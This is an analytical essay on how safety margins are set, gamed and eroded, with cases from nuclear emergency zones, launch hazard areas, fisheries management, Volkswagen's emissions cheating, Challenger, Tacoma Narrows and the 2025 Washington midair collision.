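A small modular reactor produces at most 1,000 megawatts of heat per unit, about a third as much as a typical large reactor. Developers argued that a smaller core contains less radioactive material and that their designs would release it more slowly. NuScale, an American developer, places its reactors below ground in a pool of water. NuScale's *Understanding Emergency Planning Zones* says that a zone ending at the site boundary reduces the need for sirens and other alert systems. World Nuclear News' *US regulator approves methodology for SMR emergency planning* reports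 that industrial customers for the plant's heat could also move closer.

A reactor's small size alone does not justify a zone that ends at the fence. Under the rule for poor weather, a reactor that releases a tenth as much needs about a fifth of the distance, so ten miles would become about two. Shrinking the zone to a quarter of a mile would require a release about 250 times smaller. Most of that reduction has to be justified by claims about how likely an accident is, how much of the core's contents would escape and how quickly, which are all harder to check than the size of the core.

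In December 2015 NuScale (2015) submitted a method for calculating the size of the emergency planning zone. The NRC noted during its review that the choice of accident sequences could affect the result. In October 2022 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2022), a panel of experts that advises the NRC, found the third revision technically adequate and agreed with the NRC staff's approval. The approval covers only the method. The distance it produces depends on local conditions such as earthquake hazard, according to Nuclear News' *ACRS backs NuScale’s smaller, PRA-informed emergency planning zone* (2022). NuScale expects that the zone could end at the site boundary at a wide range of sites, but only plants of its design may use the method.

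A general rule followed in NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023). A plant that uses it needs an emergency planning zone only where two conditions hold:

1. The projected dose exceeds 1 rem over 96 hours, taking account of the accident's likelihood, size and timing and of the weather.
2. People would need prompt protective measures that authorities have planned in advance.

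The second condition can remove a zone even where doses beyond the fence would exceed 1 rem, if the applicant shows that officials would have time to respond without a ready-made plan. The NRC cites an earlier example in which it considered ten hours enough. As the r × t term in the general formula implies, a slower accident needs less distance. If the zone ends at the fence, state and local authorities do not have to take part in radiological drills. The rule also replaces the 50-mile food zone with a requirement to describe how authorities would find and block contaminated food.

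### What critics answered

Most published objections date from the 2020 proposal. Utility Dive quotes Jeff Baran, then an NRC commissioner, calling it "a radical departure from more than 40 years of radiological emergency planning". The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which reviews evacuation plans around reactors, called the NRC's claim of equal protection "unsupported". Baran pointed out in Beyond Nuclear International's *No emergency planning zones for SMRs?* (2020) that FEMA would have no role in judging the plans of a plant whose zone ended at its boundary.

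Critics also pointed to the 2011 Fukushima accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) noted that the US government had urged Americans within 50 miles of the plant to leave, five times the distance US authorities use when planning evacuations. Edwin Lyman of the same group argued that the NRC should consider enlarging the ten-mile zone. The 50-mile advice is weak evidence about small reactors, because Fukushima's reactors were large and the advice reflected officials' caution rather than how far dangerous doses spread.

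Baran also drew a more convincing lesson from Fukushima, that one natural disaster can damage several reactors. A small-reactor plant may have many side by side. The 1962 rule lets an applicant size the exclusion area for each reactor separately if an accident in one would not start an accident in another. Two reactors can pass that test and still fail in the same earthquake. The advisory committee concluded that NuScale's method dealt adequately with earthquakes and multiple reactors, but that finding does not extend to other developers' designs.

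Regulators once treated a reactor's novelty as a reason to site it farther from people. Under what appears to be an early draft of the siting criteria, in the NRC's files, reactors of novel and unproven design needed more isolated sites, and the required isolation increased with the uncertainty about their behaviour. According to the original rule, also in those files, regulators expected operating experience to help them judge how far engineered safeguards could replace isolation. NuScale obtained its approval before anyone had built one of its plants.

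### The rewrite of 2025 and 2026

An executive order in 2025 prompted a wholesale rewrite of the NRC's rules. A new set of licensing rules, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Population-related considerations*, keeps the exclusion area and the 25 rem dose. The new rules apply that dose to any two-hour period rather than only the first two hours, as the 1962 rule does, so they also cover a release that peaks late.

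The ten-mile zone may be the next to change. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported in July that the NRC had proposed a further 553 pages of changes. The proposals cover siting and emergency preparedness, according to *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports nuclear power. The group welcomed much of the rewrite but asked for guardrails and for the NRC to publish what its staff send to the commissioners. In late August, CustomsMobile's copy of the federal code still referred to NUREG-0396 for the zones around power reactors.

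### Launch hazard areas

A rocket's hazard area is also based on a hypothetical accident, but its size depends on how likely that accident is. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) lists the analyses used to set it. The operator models the planned flight path, the paths the rocket might take after a malfunction, and the debris that a break-up would produce. The operator then combines these with the probability of failure and the location of people on the ground to map the hazard area and calculate the risk from debris.

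Under eCFR's *Safety criteria*, an operator may launch only if each risk to the public is within a set limit. The FAA limits collective risk to one expected casualty per 10,000 launches, counting harm from falling wreckage, explosions and toxic gas. The chance that any one member of the public becomes a casualty may not exceed one in a million per launch. The chance that an aircraft is hit by debris that could cause a casualty also may not exceed one in a million. ProPublica quotes the researcher Aaron Boley as saying that as little as 300 grams of debris could destroy an aircraft.

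Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking up over a stretch of sea, and the debris would then have a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting an airliner. The combined chance is 1 in 2 million, which is below the limit of 1 in 1 million, so the airspace can stay open. If the chance of a break-up rises to 1 in 100, the combined chance becomes 1 in 200,000, five times the limit. The FAA must then extend the closed zone to cover this airspace, even though the debris is no more dangerous than before.

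*SpaceX Readies IFT-9 Starship Test Flight, Explains IFT-8 Failure* (2025) recounts how Starship failed over the Caribbean on 16 January 2025 and again on 6 March. For the next flight, in May, the FAA extended the aircraft hazard area from about 885 nautical miles to about 1,600 (1,639 and 2,963 kilometres in heise's *Next SpaceX Starship launch approved*). The new area ran from the launch site in Texas across the Gulf and past Florida to the Turks and Caicos Islands, and the closures affected more than 70 air routes, according to FLYING's *SpaceX Starship Flight 9 Will Suspend More Than 70 Air Routes*.

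O'Kane (2025) explains in *SpaceX’s Starship cleared to return to flight with expanded ‘hazard areas’* that the two failures had raised the estimated probability of another. FLYING's *FAA Approves SpaceX Starship Return to Flight With New Safety Considerations* gives a second reason: SpaceX planned to reuse a Starship booster for the first time. Novelty was therefore a reason for a larger zone in this case.

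### Who produced the evidence

In both cases, the company that wanted to operate supplied the analysis and a regulator reviewed it. NuScale wrote the method for sizing its own zone, and SpaceX supplied the updated safety analysis that led to the larger hazard area. Both changes were recalibrations in form, because the tolerated dose and risk stayed the same while the estimates changed. But the evidence for SpaceX's larger hazard area was much stronger, because its analysis had to account for two actual break-ups, while NuScale's relied on calculated accidents in a reactor with no operating record.

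Evidence of danger also builds up faster than evidence of safety. If Starship's true chance of failure had been 1% per flight, two failures in a row would have been a 1-in-10,000 event, so two flights were enough to rule out a rate that low. If a hundred small reactors ran for 30 years without a serious release, statisticians could say with 95% confidence only that each reactor's yearly chance of one was below about 1 in 1,000. Regulators who shrink a reactor zone must therefore rely on calculation for decades.

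The companies also had different incentives. A smaller zone would save NuScale's customers money, but people living nearby would lose the drills and alert systems. Airlines and their passengers bore much of the immediate cost of the larger launch area, so SpaceX had less reason to resist it.

The 2023 reactor rule requires operators to hold drills and keep quarterly records of their emergency performance. These records can show whether staff respond well. Unlike the height monitoring behind the smaller aircraft separation, they cannot show whether the buffer was based on the right estimate of the release's size.

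## How operators crowd the edge of a buffer and get it moved

Operators adapt to a buffer, but planners usually calculate it as if they won't. Fishing boats gather along the border of a closed area, ministers vote for a bigger catch than the rule allows, and skippers with a fixed number of days at sea buy better sonar. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised an emissions test. Unlike NuScale and SpaceX, most of these operators gave regulators no new analysis of the danger, so any loss of protection was erosion.

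### Fishing at the border of a reserve

A no-take marine reserve is a stretch of sea where nobody may fish. But fish swim out of it, and boats often wait just outside to catch them. This is legal and is known as "fishing the line".

Kellner, Tetreault and colleagues (2007), in *Fishing the line near marine reserves in single and multispecies fisheries*, worked out how many boats should fish along a reserve's edge. They modelled a straight coast with a reserve across the middle third. The fish move at random, and their numbers grow more slowly where they are crowded. The total amount of fishing stays the same after the reserve is created, so the boats that worked in the middle third must go elsewhere.

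Competing boats move to wherever an hour's fishing brings in the most, until no spot is better than any other. In the model, this leaves some boats on the border and the rest spread evenly over the open water. If the fish hardly move, few cross the border and few boats fish there. If they move a lot, their density evens out along the whole coast and every kilometre produces the same number of new fish, so the reserve, which covers a third of the coast, produces a third of them. Boats can catch those fish only as they come out, so about a third of all fishing is at the border.

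A fleet under a single owner would put even more of its effort at the reserve's border, 33% to 100% of it in the cases Kellner and colleagues ran. Heavy fishing thins out the fish there, and the sharper drop in density draws more of them out of the reserve.

Observers have seen boats do roughly this. Near a reserve on Santa Catalina Island in California, one of Kellner's co-authors found that 56% of the fishing effort within 1,000 metres of the border was in the first 200 metres, where an even spread would have put 20%. The sample was only 25 anglers, but Cope, Tougher and colleagues later tracked far more boats by radar, around five protected areas in California during 2019, in *Coastal radar as a tool for continuous and fine-scale monitoring*. They counted a track as possible fishing if the vessel idled, turned often or kept to a slow, steady speed.

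Possible fishing clustered near the borders of protected areas at all three study sites. Around one reserve near Santa Barbara, activity in a 200-metre band along the border rose significantly when the lobster season opened. About 10% of all tracks showed possible fishing inside the protected areas, and 23% showed it either inside them or within a kilometre of them. These figures are upper bounds, because a slow sailing boat can look like a trawler and two of the five areas allowed some kinds of fishing.

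Fishing boats that stay outside a marine reserve can still reduce the number of fish inside it. *A meta-analysis reveals edge effects within marine protected areas* (Ohayon, Granot and Belmaker, 2021) combined counts of fish and invertebrates from 27 no-take areas. Populations at the border were 60% smaller than in the core, and the decline began about a kilometre inside the border. In a circular reserve of 10 square kilometres, that outer kilometre makes up 81% of the area. Ohayon and colleagues estimate that reserves smaller than this, 64% of the world's total, may hold only about half the population expected for their area.

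Defenders of the practice reply that the reserve produced some of the fish the boats catch. The University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *New study shows spillover benefits from large marine protected areas* reports that fleets near large reserves caught on average 12% to 18% more tuna for the same effort, and that the benefit was strongest just outside the border. According to Mongabay's *Study finds signs of tuna abundance outside marine protected areas* (2025), some fisheries scientists argue that reserves are a poor way to manage fisheries, and one criticised the tuna study.

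Kellner and colleagues' model partly supports the defenders. The whole coast often held more fish when a coordinated fleet concentrated on the reserve's border than when boats spread the same effort evenly, because waters farther away were fished less. But creating the reserve increased both the catch and the stock only if the species was moderately mobile and already overfished. In fisheries that take several species, a fast-moving species attracts boats to the border, and those boats also deplete slower species, which have few fish leaving the reserve to replace those caught.

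A reserve can therefore still work if its planners expected crowding at the border. Crowding does the most damage where planners drew the border tightly around the habitat they wanted to protect, because the outer edge of that habitat then has to serve as the buffer.

### Voting for a bigger catch

Boats fishing at the edge of a reserve accept its boundary, but EU fisheries ministers can change their catch limits every autumn. They set the next year's quotas then, after ICES has given its advice and the European Commission has made a proposal.

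Much of the time, EU fisheries ministers stay close to the science. According to the European Commission's *EU Fisheries Ministers Agree on Fishing Opportunities for 2026*, they set 81% of Atlantic fishing opportunities for that year at levels consistent with maximum sustainable yield. The other 19% may also have been within scientific advice, since ICES cannot estimate that yield for every stock. In a 2026 overview, the Commission also reports a long decline in fishing pressure. In 2003 average fishing mortality was above the target rate by 49% in the Baltic, 48% in the Celtic Seas and 73% in the Greater North Sea. By 2023 it was below the target in all three.

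Ministers find it harder to set limits for depleted stocks. Since 2019 ICES has advised against catching any herring in the western Baltic, according to Coalition Clean Baltic's *Fisheries Ministers Risk Breaking EU Law, Jeopardising Baltic Sea Recovery*. It gave the same advice for eastern Baltic cod from 2020 and western Baltic cod from 2025. Ministers still allow boats to land some of these fish as by-catch, meaning fish caught accidentally while fishing for other species. In August 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the by-catch limit for western Baltic herring by 45%, according to The Brussels Times' *Baltic cod faces 88% by-catch cut under stricter EU fishing rules* (2026). In October ministers left the limit unchanged and kept an exemption for small boats, according to The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* (2026).

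The excess for central Baltic herring can be measured against a legal ceiling. Article 4(6) of the EU's management plan for the Baltic requires quotas that leave less than a 5% probability of a stock falling below Blim, the size below which ICES expects fewer young fish. In October 2025 the herring stock was above Blim but below its trigger. Most of the figures in this table come from *Q&A* (2026) by the Baltic Sea Centre, a research centre at Stockholm University.

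| Total catch for 2026, in tonnes | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 18,809 | A 50% chance that the stock is back at its trigger by 2027 |
| 103,073 | The most that the 5% rule allowed |
| 120,378 | Bottom of ICES's main advised range, with a 5.9% risk of falling below Blim |
| 123,463 | The quota ministers agreed, including Russia's share, with a risk of about 6.1% by interpolation |
| 157,996 | Top of ICES's main advised range, with an 8.1% risk |

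The quota was 20% above the legal ceiling, so critics could say ministers had broken the law, but ministers could reply that they had followed the scientists, because it was near the bottom of the range in ICES's main advice. The extra 20,390 tonnes added only about one percentage point to the risk for that year. But the stock has been below its trigger since the 1980s, and the quota was more than six times the catch that would have given it an even chance of a quick recovery.

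### The attempt to delete the 5% rule

The dispute over Article 4(6) began in May 2023, when ICES reported that two Baltic herring stocks had too high a risk of falling below Blim even if nobody fished them. *Weakening the management of Baltic fisheries* (Berkow, 2024) describes what followed. In August the Commission proposed closing the fisheries that targeted the two stocks. Ministers refused in October and instead agreed large quotas and temporary limits on trawling. On 6 December the Commission proposed deleting the article, without a public consultation or impact assessment. The European Parliament rejected the proposal.

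In December 2025, 15 EU countries revived the idea and asked the Commission to act, and in May 2026 the Commission called for evidence on the 5% rule in the Baltic, the North Sea and the western waters. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on fisheries multiannual plans* (2026) gives two reasons for changing the rule: it can cause abrupt cuts from one year to the next, and its overlap with other measures creates legal uncertainty.

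The argument about overlap is weak. Article 5 of the plan also protects depleted stocks, and Sweden's minister for rural affairs, Peter Kullgren, has said it is unclear which article takes precedence. The Baltic Sea Centre replies that the two articles serve different purposes. Article 5 applies when this year's estimate puts a stock below its trigger or below Blim, and it calls for measures that bring the stock back quickly. Article 4(6) concerns the forecast for the end of the coming fishing year and requires quotas to meet the 5% test "in any event". Ministers can comply with both by choosing a quota that passes the test and then adding any other measures the stock needs to recover.

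The Commission had also argued in 2023 that Article 4(6) was redundant, because the plan's definition of sustainable fishing rates already contains a 5% limit. Berkow points out that the definition refers to the average risk in simulations that often cover 50 years or more, so it doesn't limit next year's risk for a stock that is already low. At the time, ICES was publishing ranges of fishing rates for the two herring stocks that gave each stock a more than 20% chance of being below Blim in 2025.

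The complaint about abrupt cuts has more merit. The example stock, with a Blim of 100,000 tonnes and a σ of 0.2, needs a forecast of at least 139,000 tonnes to pass the test. If the forecast without fishing is 150,000 tonnes, boats may take about 11,000 (assuming that each tonne caught lowers the forecast by a tonne). If the next year's forecast is just over 7% lower, the allowed catch falls to zero. When even a zero catch fails the test, as in 2023, the rule gives ministers no guidance beyond closing the fishery.

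Berkow answers that a short-term cut is an investment, since a stock that stays depleted yields smaller catches year after year. That is true, but fishers who lose a season may go out of business before the stock recovers. It would be better to keep the ceiling on risk than to delete it, and to cut catches earlier and more gradually as a stock approaches the danger zone. The Commission could consider this approach, because in its call for evidence it also asks how managers could set "rebuilding trajectories" that give fishers a steadier income.

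People also disagree about whether fishing is to blame for the decline of Baltic stocks. The Commission attributes the decline to changes in the wider ecosystem and defends the plan as useful, according to Agence Europe's *Baltic Sea fish-stock management plan is proving its worth*. An analysis for the European Parliament found four of the plan's seven stocks in critical danger, as Agence Europe's *A study commissioned by European Parliament confirms failure of Baltic stock management* reports. Even if the Commission is right about the cause, there is still a case for the buffer, because a stock that produces fewer young for any reason can support less fishing.

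The rule stands for now, and pressure on it has eased because herring has increased. The Baltic Sea Centre expected the rule not to constrain the two largest herring stocks for 2027. In October, ministers raised the central Baltic quota by 71%, more than the 49% the Commission had proposed but still below the scientific advice. In November, the Commission left a revision of the Common Fisheries Policy, the law behind all these plans, out of its 2027 programme, according to Seas At Risk's *NGOs Welcome European Commission Decision to Stick With Common Fisheries Policy* (2026). Article 4(6) is in a separate regulation, so that decision does not settle its future.

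### Mackerel and the missing total

Governments can also exceed a scientific limit without anyone voting to do so. Several coastal states share the mackerel of the Northeast Atlantic, and they have to agree on a total catch and on how to divide it. Suppose scientists advise a total of 200,000 tonnes, and four fleets claim 40%, 30%, 30% and 25% of it. Each fleet has based its claim on the scientific figure, but together they will take 250,000 tonnes.

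The states had not agreed a total for 2026 when EU ministers met in December 2025, so the EU set a provisional quota for the first six months, in line with ICES advice (European Commission, 2025). This was a cut of 70%, according to WeAreAquaculture's *European fisheries ministers strike deal on 2026 catch limits*, and Ireland, with the largest share of the EU's quota in western waters, had the most to lose. *Europêche urges targeted fisheries policy reform* (Strong, 2026) reports that ten months later Europêche, the European fishing industry's association, was still asking the EU to resolve the dispute and defend its established share.

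A country that cuts its own catch in such a dispute bears the whole loss, while every fleet shares the benefit to the stock. The cut may also weaken the country's claim to a large share later. Better estimates of the stock would not change either incentive.

### Better boats under the same number of days

Some fisheries limit fishing effort instead of the catch. The EU calculates effort from a vessel's size, engine power and days spent fishing, as Maturana (2025) explains in *EU agrees on fishing quotas for 2026 after intense negotiations*. A larger engine therefore counts towards the limit, but better sonar, a more accurate satellite plotter or an improved net does not.

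Kellner and colleagues use the standard equation for the effect of effort on a stock:

F = qE

Fishing mortality (F) is effort (E) times catchability (q), the mortality that one unit of effort causes. A limit on fishing days holds E steady, but skippers who want to catch more can still raise q. Even those who only replace worn-out equipment tend to raise it, because they usually buy something better.

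Palomares and Pauly (2019), in *On the creeping increase of vessels' fishing power*, combined more than 50 published estimates of this growth and found that fishing power rises by roughly 2% a year, which doubles it in about 35 years. Over 20 years it grows by a factor of 1.02²⁰ = 1.49, so a fleet that keeps exactly to its permitted days will be fishing almost 50% harder. If the fishing mortality rate F starts at 0.30, it will rise to about 0.45, and the share of the stock that boats would remove in a year if nothing else killed the fish will rise from 26% to 36%.

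The result is sensitive to the rate. In the last column of this table, managers begin with a fishing rate 25% below the limit.

| Yearly rise in fishing power | Fishing power after 20 years | Days that would keep F constant, as a share of the original | Years until a 25% buffer is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.22 times | 82% | 29 |
| 2% | 1.49 times | 67% | 15 |
| 3% | 1.81 times | 55% | 10 |
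| 4% | 2.19 times | 46% | 7 |

This kind of erosion is easy to overlook because nobody has to break a rule or ask for a change. It can also distort the measurements that would reveal it. If scientists judge the size of a fish stock by how much a boat catches in a day, better equipment keeps the daily catch up while the stock declines.

The western Mediterranean has a limit on fishing days, but World Fishing cites official assessments that 55% of its stocks are overfished and that fishing mortality is around 1.6 times the sustainable level. Ministers nevertheless kept fishing days at their 2025 level. If fishing power grew by 2% a year and the number of days stayed the same, fishing mortality would rise to nearly 1.8 times the sustainable level in five years. Europêche wants "workable fishing days" for 2027 and argues that ministers should take account of the conservation efforts fishers have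 already made. Those efforts may be real, but managers can't tell how much fishing has fallen until they allow for growth in fishing power.

A catch quota avoids this problem because it counts the fish themselves. Fishers can still get around it by recording one species as another, and Agence Europe mentions that ICES has referred to false declarations in the Baltic. AI developers face a similar problem when a model's abilities grow in ways that a capped measure leaves out.

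### Passing the test instead of meeting the limit

Volkswagen evaded an emissions limit by cheating on the test, without getting the limit itself changed. US rules allowed its diesel cars to emit at most 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, and regulators checked this in a laboratory, with the car running on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. In September 2015 the EPA accused the company of installing software that detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

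Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. The laboratory's equipment was accurate, so an engineer who calculated σ from repeated laboratory tests would have seen a small error and concluded that a small buffer was enough.

### What a wider buffer would have changed

A wider buffer does help against fishing along the border. Ohayon and colleagues found no decline towards the border in reserves surrounded by a buffer zone. The evidence is thinner than for their main result, because only 41 of 147 sets of samples came from such reserves, and these may have been better managed in other ways. But there is good reason to believe it, because the damage reaches only a limited distance into a reserve: about 150 metres for animals that stay in one place, 400 metres for lobsters and other slow movers, and 1,500 metres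 for mobile fish. If managers close an extra 1,500 metres of sea around a reef, boats will crowd the new border, but most of the reef's fish will be beyond their reach.

Ministers would probably have fought a wider buffer harder. If the Baltic plan tolerated a risk of 1% instead of 5%, fishing the example stock would require a forecast of about 159,000 tonnes instead of 139,000. A fleet that is now allowed to take 11,000 tonnes would have to stay in port, and its government would have more reason to ask for the rule's removal. A stricter ceiling would still save some fish if ministers exceeded it by the same 20%. But the 5% rule stayed in place because ministers could not delete it without the Parliament's consent.

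Widening a buffer only delays the point at which rising fishing power uses it up. If fishing power grows by 2% a year, a fleet uses up a 25% buffer in 15 years and a 50% buffer in 35. Managers could instead cut the permitted fishing days by about 2% every year, which would preserve the original buffer as long as their estimate of the growth was right.

A wider buffer would not have made Volkswagen's cars any cleaner. If regulators had halved the limit to 0.035 grams per mile, the company could have programmed the software to meet it in the laboratory and left the cars' emissions on the road unchanged.

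## How past success uses up a margin

People can use up a safety buffer unintentionally through ordinary work, when they treat each period without an accident as evidence that the buffer is larger than they need. Volkswagen's programmers, by contrast, knew what their software was for, and skippers who fish along a reserve's border choose to be there.

### Drift towards a boundary nobody can see

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, gave an influential account of this drift. Workers usually have many ways to do a job, and Rasmussen pictures these as a space with three edges. Beyond the first the firm loses too much money, beyond the second the workload is more than staff will accept, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Managers press for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort, which pushes daily practice away from the first two edges and towards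 the third.

People seldom notice how close they are to an accident, because hazardous systems have several defences and losing one usually has no visible effect. Suppose a plant has 500 dangerous events a year and four independent defences, each of which misses 1 event in 100. All four will miss the same event about once in 200,000 years. If two defences lapse, an accident will happen once every 20 years on average, but a decade will still more likely than not pass without one.

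The lapses may also be in different departments. Rasmussen traces the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to choices about ship design, harbour design, loading, passenger numbers and schedules. Each choice made sense to the people making it, but nobody could see how much of the margin the other choices had already used.

In a 1996 study of the Challenger disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why people accept such changes and called the process "normalization of deviance". Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, describes it as a gradual shift away from standards, in which a gap between rules and practice can widen as long as nothing goes wrong. Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. The people involved in such a shift may not feel that they are breaking a rule, because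 they compare today's practice with last month's and not with the original standard.

Rasmussen's model predicts that defences will weaken most where the pressure to cut costs and save time is strongest, and that investigators of a major accident will find several defences already weak. He cites court reports on Bhopal, Chernobyl and other disasters in support. But investigators rarely examine plants that have had no accident as closely, and weak defences may be just as common there. A fair test would track the defences at many plants for years, before anyone knew which plants would have accidents.

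Vaughan's account is easier to check within one organisation. It predicts that people will relax their criteria after each harmless deviation and cite the earlier cases as the reason, and documents from the time can show whether they did. The documents alone cannot show that relaxing the criteria was a mistake, since people also relax rules when they have learned something.

### The Challenger seals

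The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas escaped. *Physics Today* recounts that two NASA engineers had urged a redesign in 1977, after tests showed that pressure opened a gap in the seals, contrary to the manufacturer's assumption. NASA rejected the advice, and by 1985 problems with the seals were appearing regularly.

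In the risk reviews before every flight, NASA reviewers took the safe return of earlier flights with damaged seals as evidence that the next would be safe. On one of those flights, gas had eroded a seal to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut to the depth of a full radius, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman objected that this misused the term "safety factor". If a bridge is meant to carry its load without damage and a crack runs a third of the way through a beam, the design has failed and there is no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing. Nobody had designed the rings to erode. The damage, which varied from flight to flight and joint to joint, meant that something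 was happening that engineers didn't understand.

NASA's officials compared the ring's strength with the damage they had seen, without knowing how much worse the damage could get. They had a formula for predicting erosion, but Feynman noted that some measurements were twice the predicted value and others half. If typical damage is one-third of the radius and a factor of two is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, then damage of a full radius is ln 3 / ln 2 = 1.58 standard deviations above typical, and about one eroded ring in 18 would fail.

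Even a precise formula would have covered only one way a seal could fail. Gas could also leak past a ring with little or no erosion, and the manufacturer's tests had found that the rubber was already less springy at 75°F. Challenger launched at 36°F, colder than any earlier Shuttle launch.

Feynman found that the written rules for the Shuttle's main engines had loosened as Vaughan's account predicts. At first, NASA seems to have certified an engine for a given time only if two samples had each run twice as long without failing. The FAA, which uses the same rule for aircraft engines, counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. After some blades cracked at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made that the limit, which removed the factor of two. Cracks appeared at 1,150 seconds in later tests. Officials also argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure,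 and by that definition no engine had failed.

### Suspension bridges before Tacoma Narrows

Designers stopped stiffening suspension bridges against wind after most of them had forgotten why it was needed. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* retells this history from a 1977 study by the engineers Sibly and Walker. In the 1850s John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, knew that wind had been wrecking suspension bridges since 1818, so his generation stiffened their decks with trusses and extra ties. This worked so well that by the 1900s failure from wind-driven motion seemed very unlikely, and designers who wanted slimmer bridges gradually left the stiffening out.

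The first design for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had trusses 25 feet deep on a main span of 2,600 feet, according to Griggs (2022). Federal officials thought its $11 million cost excessive and urged the state to consult Leon Moisseiff, a leading designer who believed that a shallower truss would be just as stiff. The bridge that opened in July 1940 had solid girders only 8 feet deep on a span of 2,800 feet. Its span was 350 times the depth of its deck, up from 104 times in the first design.

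Moisseiff had a precedent in the George Washington Bridge, which had opened in 1931 with a similar ratio of span to depth. But that bridge's deck weighed 31,000 pounds per foot, while Tacoma's weighed less than 6,000. Tacoma's span was also 72 times the width of its deck, more than twice the ratio of the older bridge. An engineer who compared only the ratio of span to depth would have thought Tacoma's design proven.

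The bridge fell four months after it opened, in what WSDOT's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* calls a relatively light wind. The federal inquiry, quoted in Structure magazine, blamed "excessive oscillations caused by wind action". As the deck twisted, it changed the way the wind pushed on it, so each twist drew more energy from the wind. Designers at the time treated wind as a steady sideways force, and the bridge was strong enough to resist that. Doubling the safety factor against a steady wind would have helped only if it had also made the deck stiffer or heavier.

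Sibly and Walker examined 143 accidents and found the same pattern in the collapses of the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and several box-girder bridges around 1970. The designers had followed accepted practice, but a factor that hardly mattered in smaller bridges caused larger ones to fail. There had usually been warnings. Before the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, for example, wind had set off potentially destructive oscillations in the Thousand Islands Bridge.

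These failures came roughly 30 years apart, perhaps because each generation of engineers forgets what the last one learned, but the evidence for a cycle is weak. In the 1990s a cable-stayed bridge seemed most likely to fail next, but none fell. The engineer Henry Petroski instead counted two footbridges that swayed under pedestrians as the next failures. Sibly's research was also mainly about failures caused by extending existing methods to new situations, as Petroski explains in American Scientist. It therefore cannot show how often extending a method leads to failure.

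### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided beside Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The airliner was about to land on runway 33. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River with a maximum height of 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the eastern bank would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach, and the gap would be smaller farther west.

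The standard minimum distance between a helicopter and an airliner there was 500 feet vertically or 1.5 miles horizontally. It did not apply if a pilot reported seeing the other aircraft and took responsibility for avoiding it. This is called visual separation, and it has no minimum distance.

The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, so the helicopter was 78 feet above its maximum height, slightly more than the whole gap. Homendy reports that three pilots from the helicopter's battalion had assumed that staying below the published height would keep them clear of airliners, but the FAA said it had not designed the routes to keep helicopters and airliners apart.

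Both of Rasmussen's pressures were present. To keep standard distances, controllers would have had to hold helicopters back and sometimes send airliners around for another approach. They were already short of room, because airliners arrived closer together than the agreed four miles about 40% of the time. Visual separation kept traffic moving and became the main method.

The practice of visual separation loosened too. An Army instructor admitted sometimes reporting distant traffic in sight before seeing it. In November 2024, inspectors heard a controller tell arriving airliners that helicopters had them in sight before the helicopter pilots had said so. On the night of the collision, the helicopter's crew twice reported that they could see the airliner, but they were unaware that they were about to collide. The airliner's crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

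Thousands of close passes were already on record. The first row of this table comes from Defense News' *Safety board calls to end helo flights* (2025), and the others come from Homendy.

| Record | Period | Close passes between helicopters and airplanes |
|---|---|---|
| Passes near the airport | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 within one nautical mile and 400 feet vertically, including 85 within 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically |
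| Radar data for Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 within 1,000 feet, including 348 within 500 feet |
| Pilots' safety reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls |

An automatic system also sent FAA reviewers 874 reports of possible risks in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers classified none as a near midair collision, because they looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule. Under visual separation, two aircraft could pass very close without breaking any. Tower staff had identified the place where the aircraft later collided as a hotspot and proposed changes to the helicopter chart, but the FAA's air traffic organisation resisted.

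In its final report, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB put the FAA's decisions first among the causes. It found that the FAA had placed a helicopter route too near a landing path, had not regularly reviewed the route or the data, and had not acted on recommendations. The NTSB also blamed overreliance on visual separation and the Army's failure to teach its pilots about altimeter error. It found that long reliance on visual separation had led to "a drift in operating practices" among controllers and helicopter crews.

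The NTSB made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. It asked the FAA to design helicopter routes with vertical separation from landing paths, define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of such encounters. It also asked for aircraft to carry receivers that warn pilots of nearby traffic, which could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision. The FAA had removed the section of Route 4 near the airport in March 2025. But the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, according to Shepardson's *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (2026). AP's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026) reports that in November 2026 lawmakers agreed to require the receivers in civilian aircraft but had not settled the rules for military ones.

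### What a clean record can show

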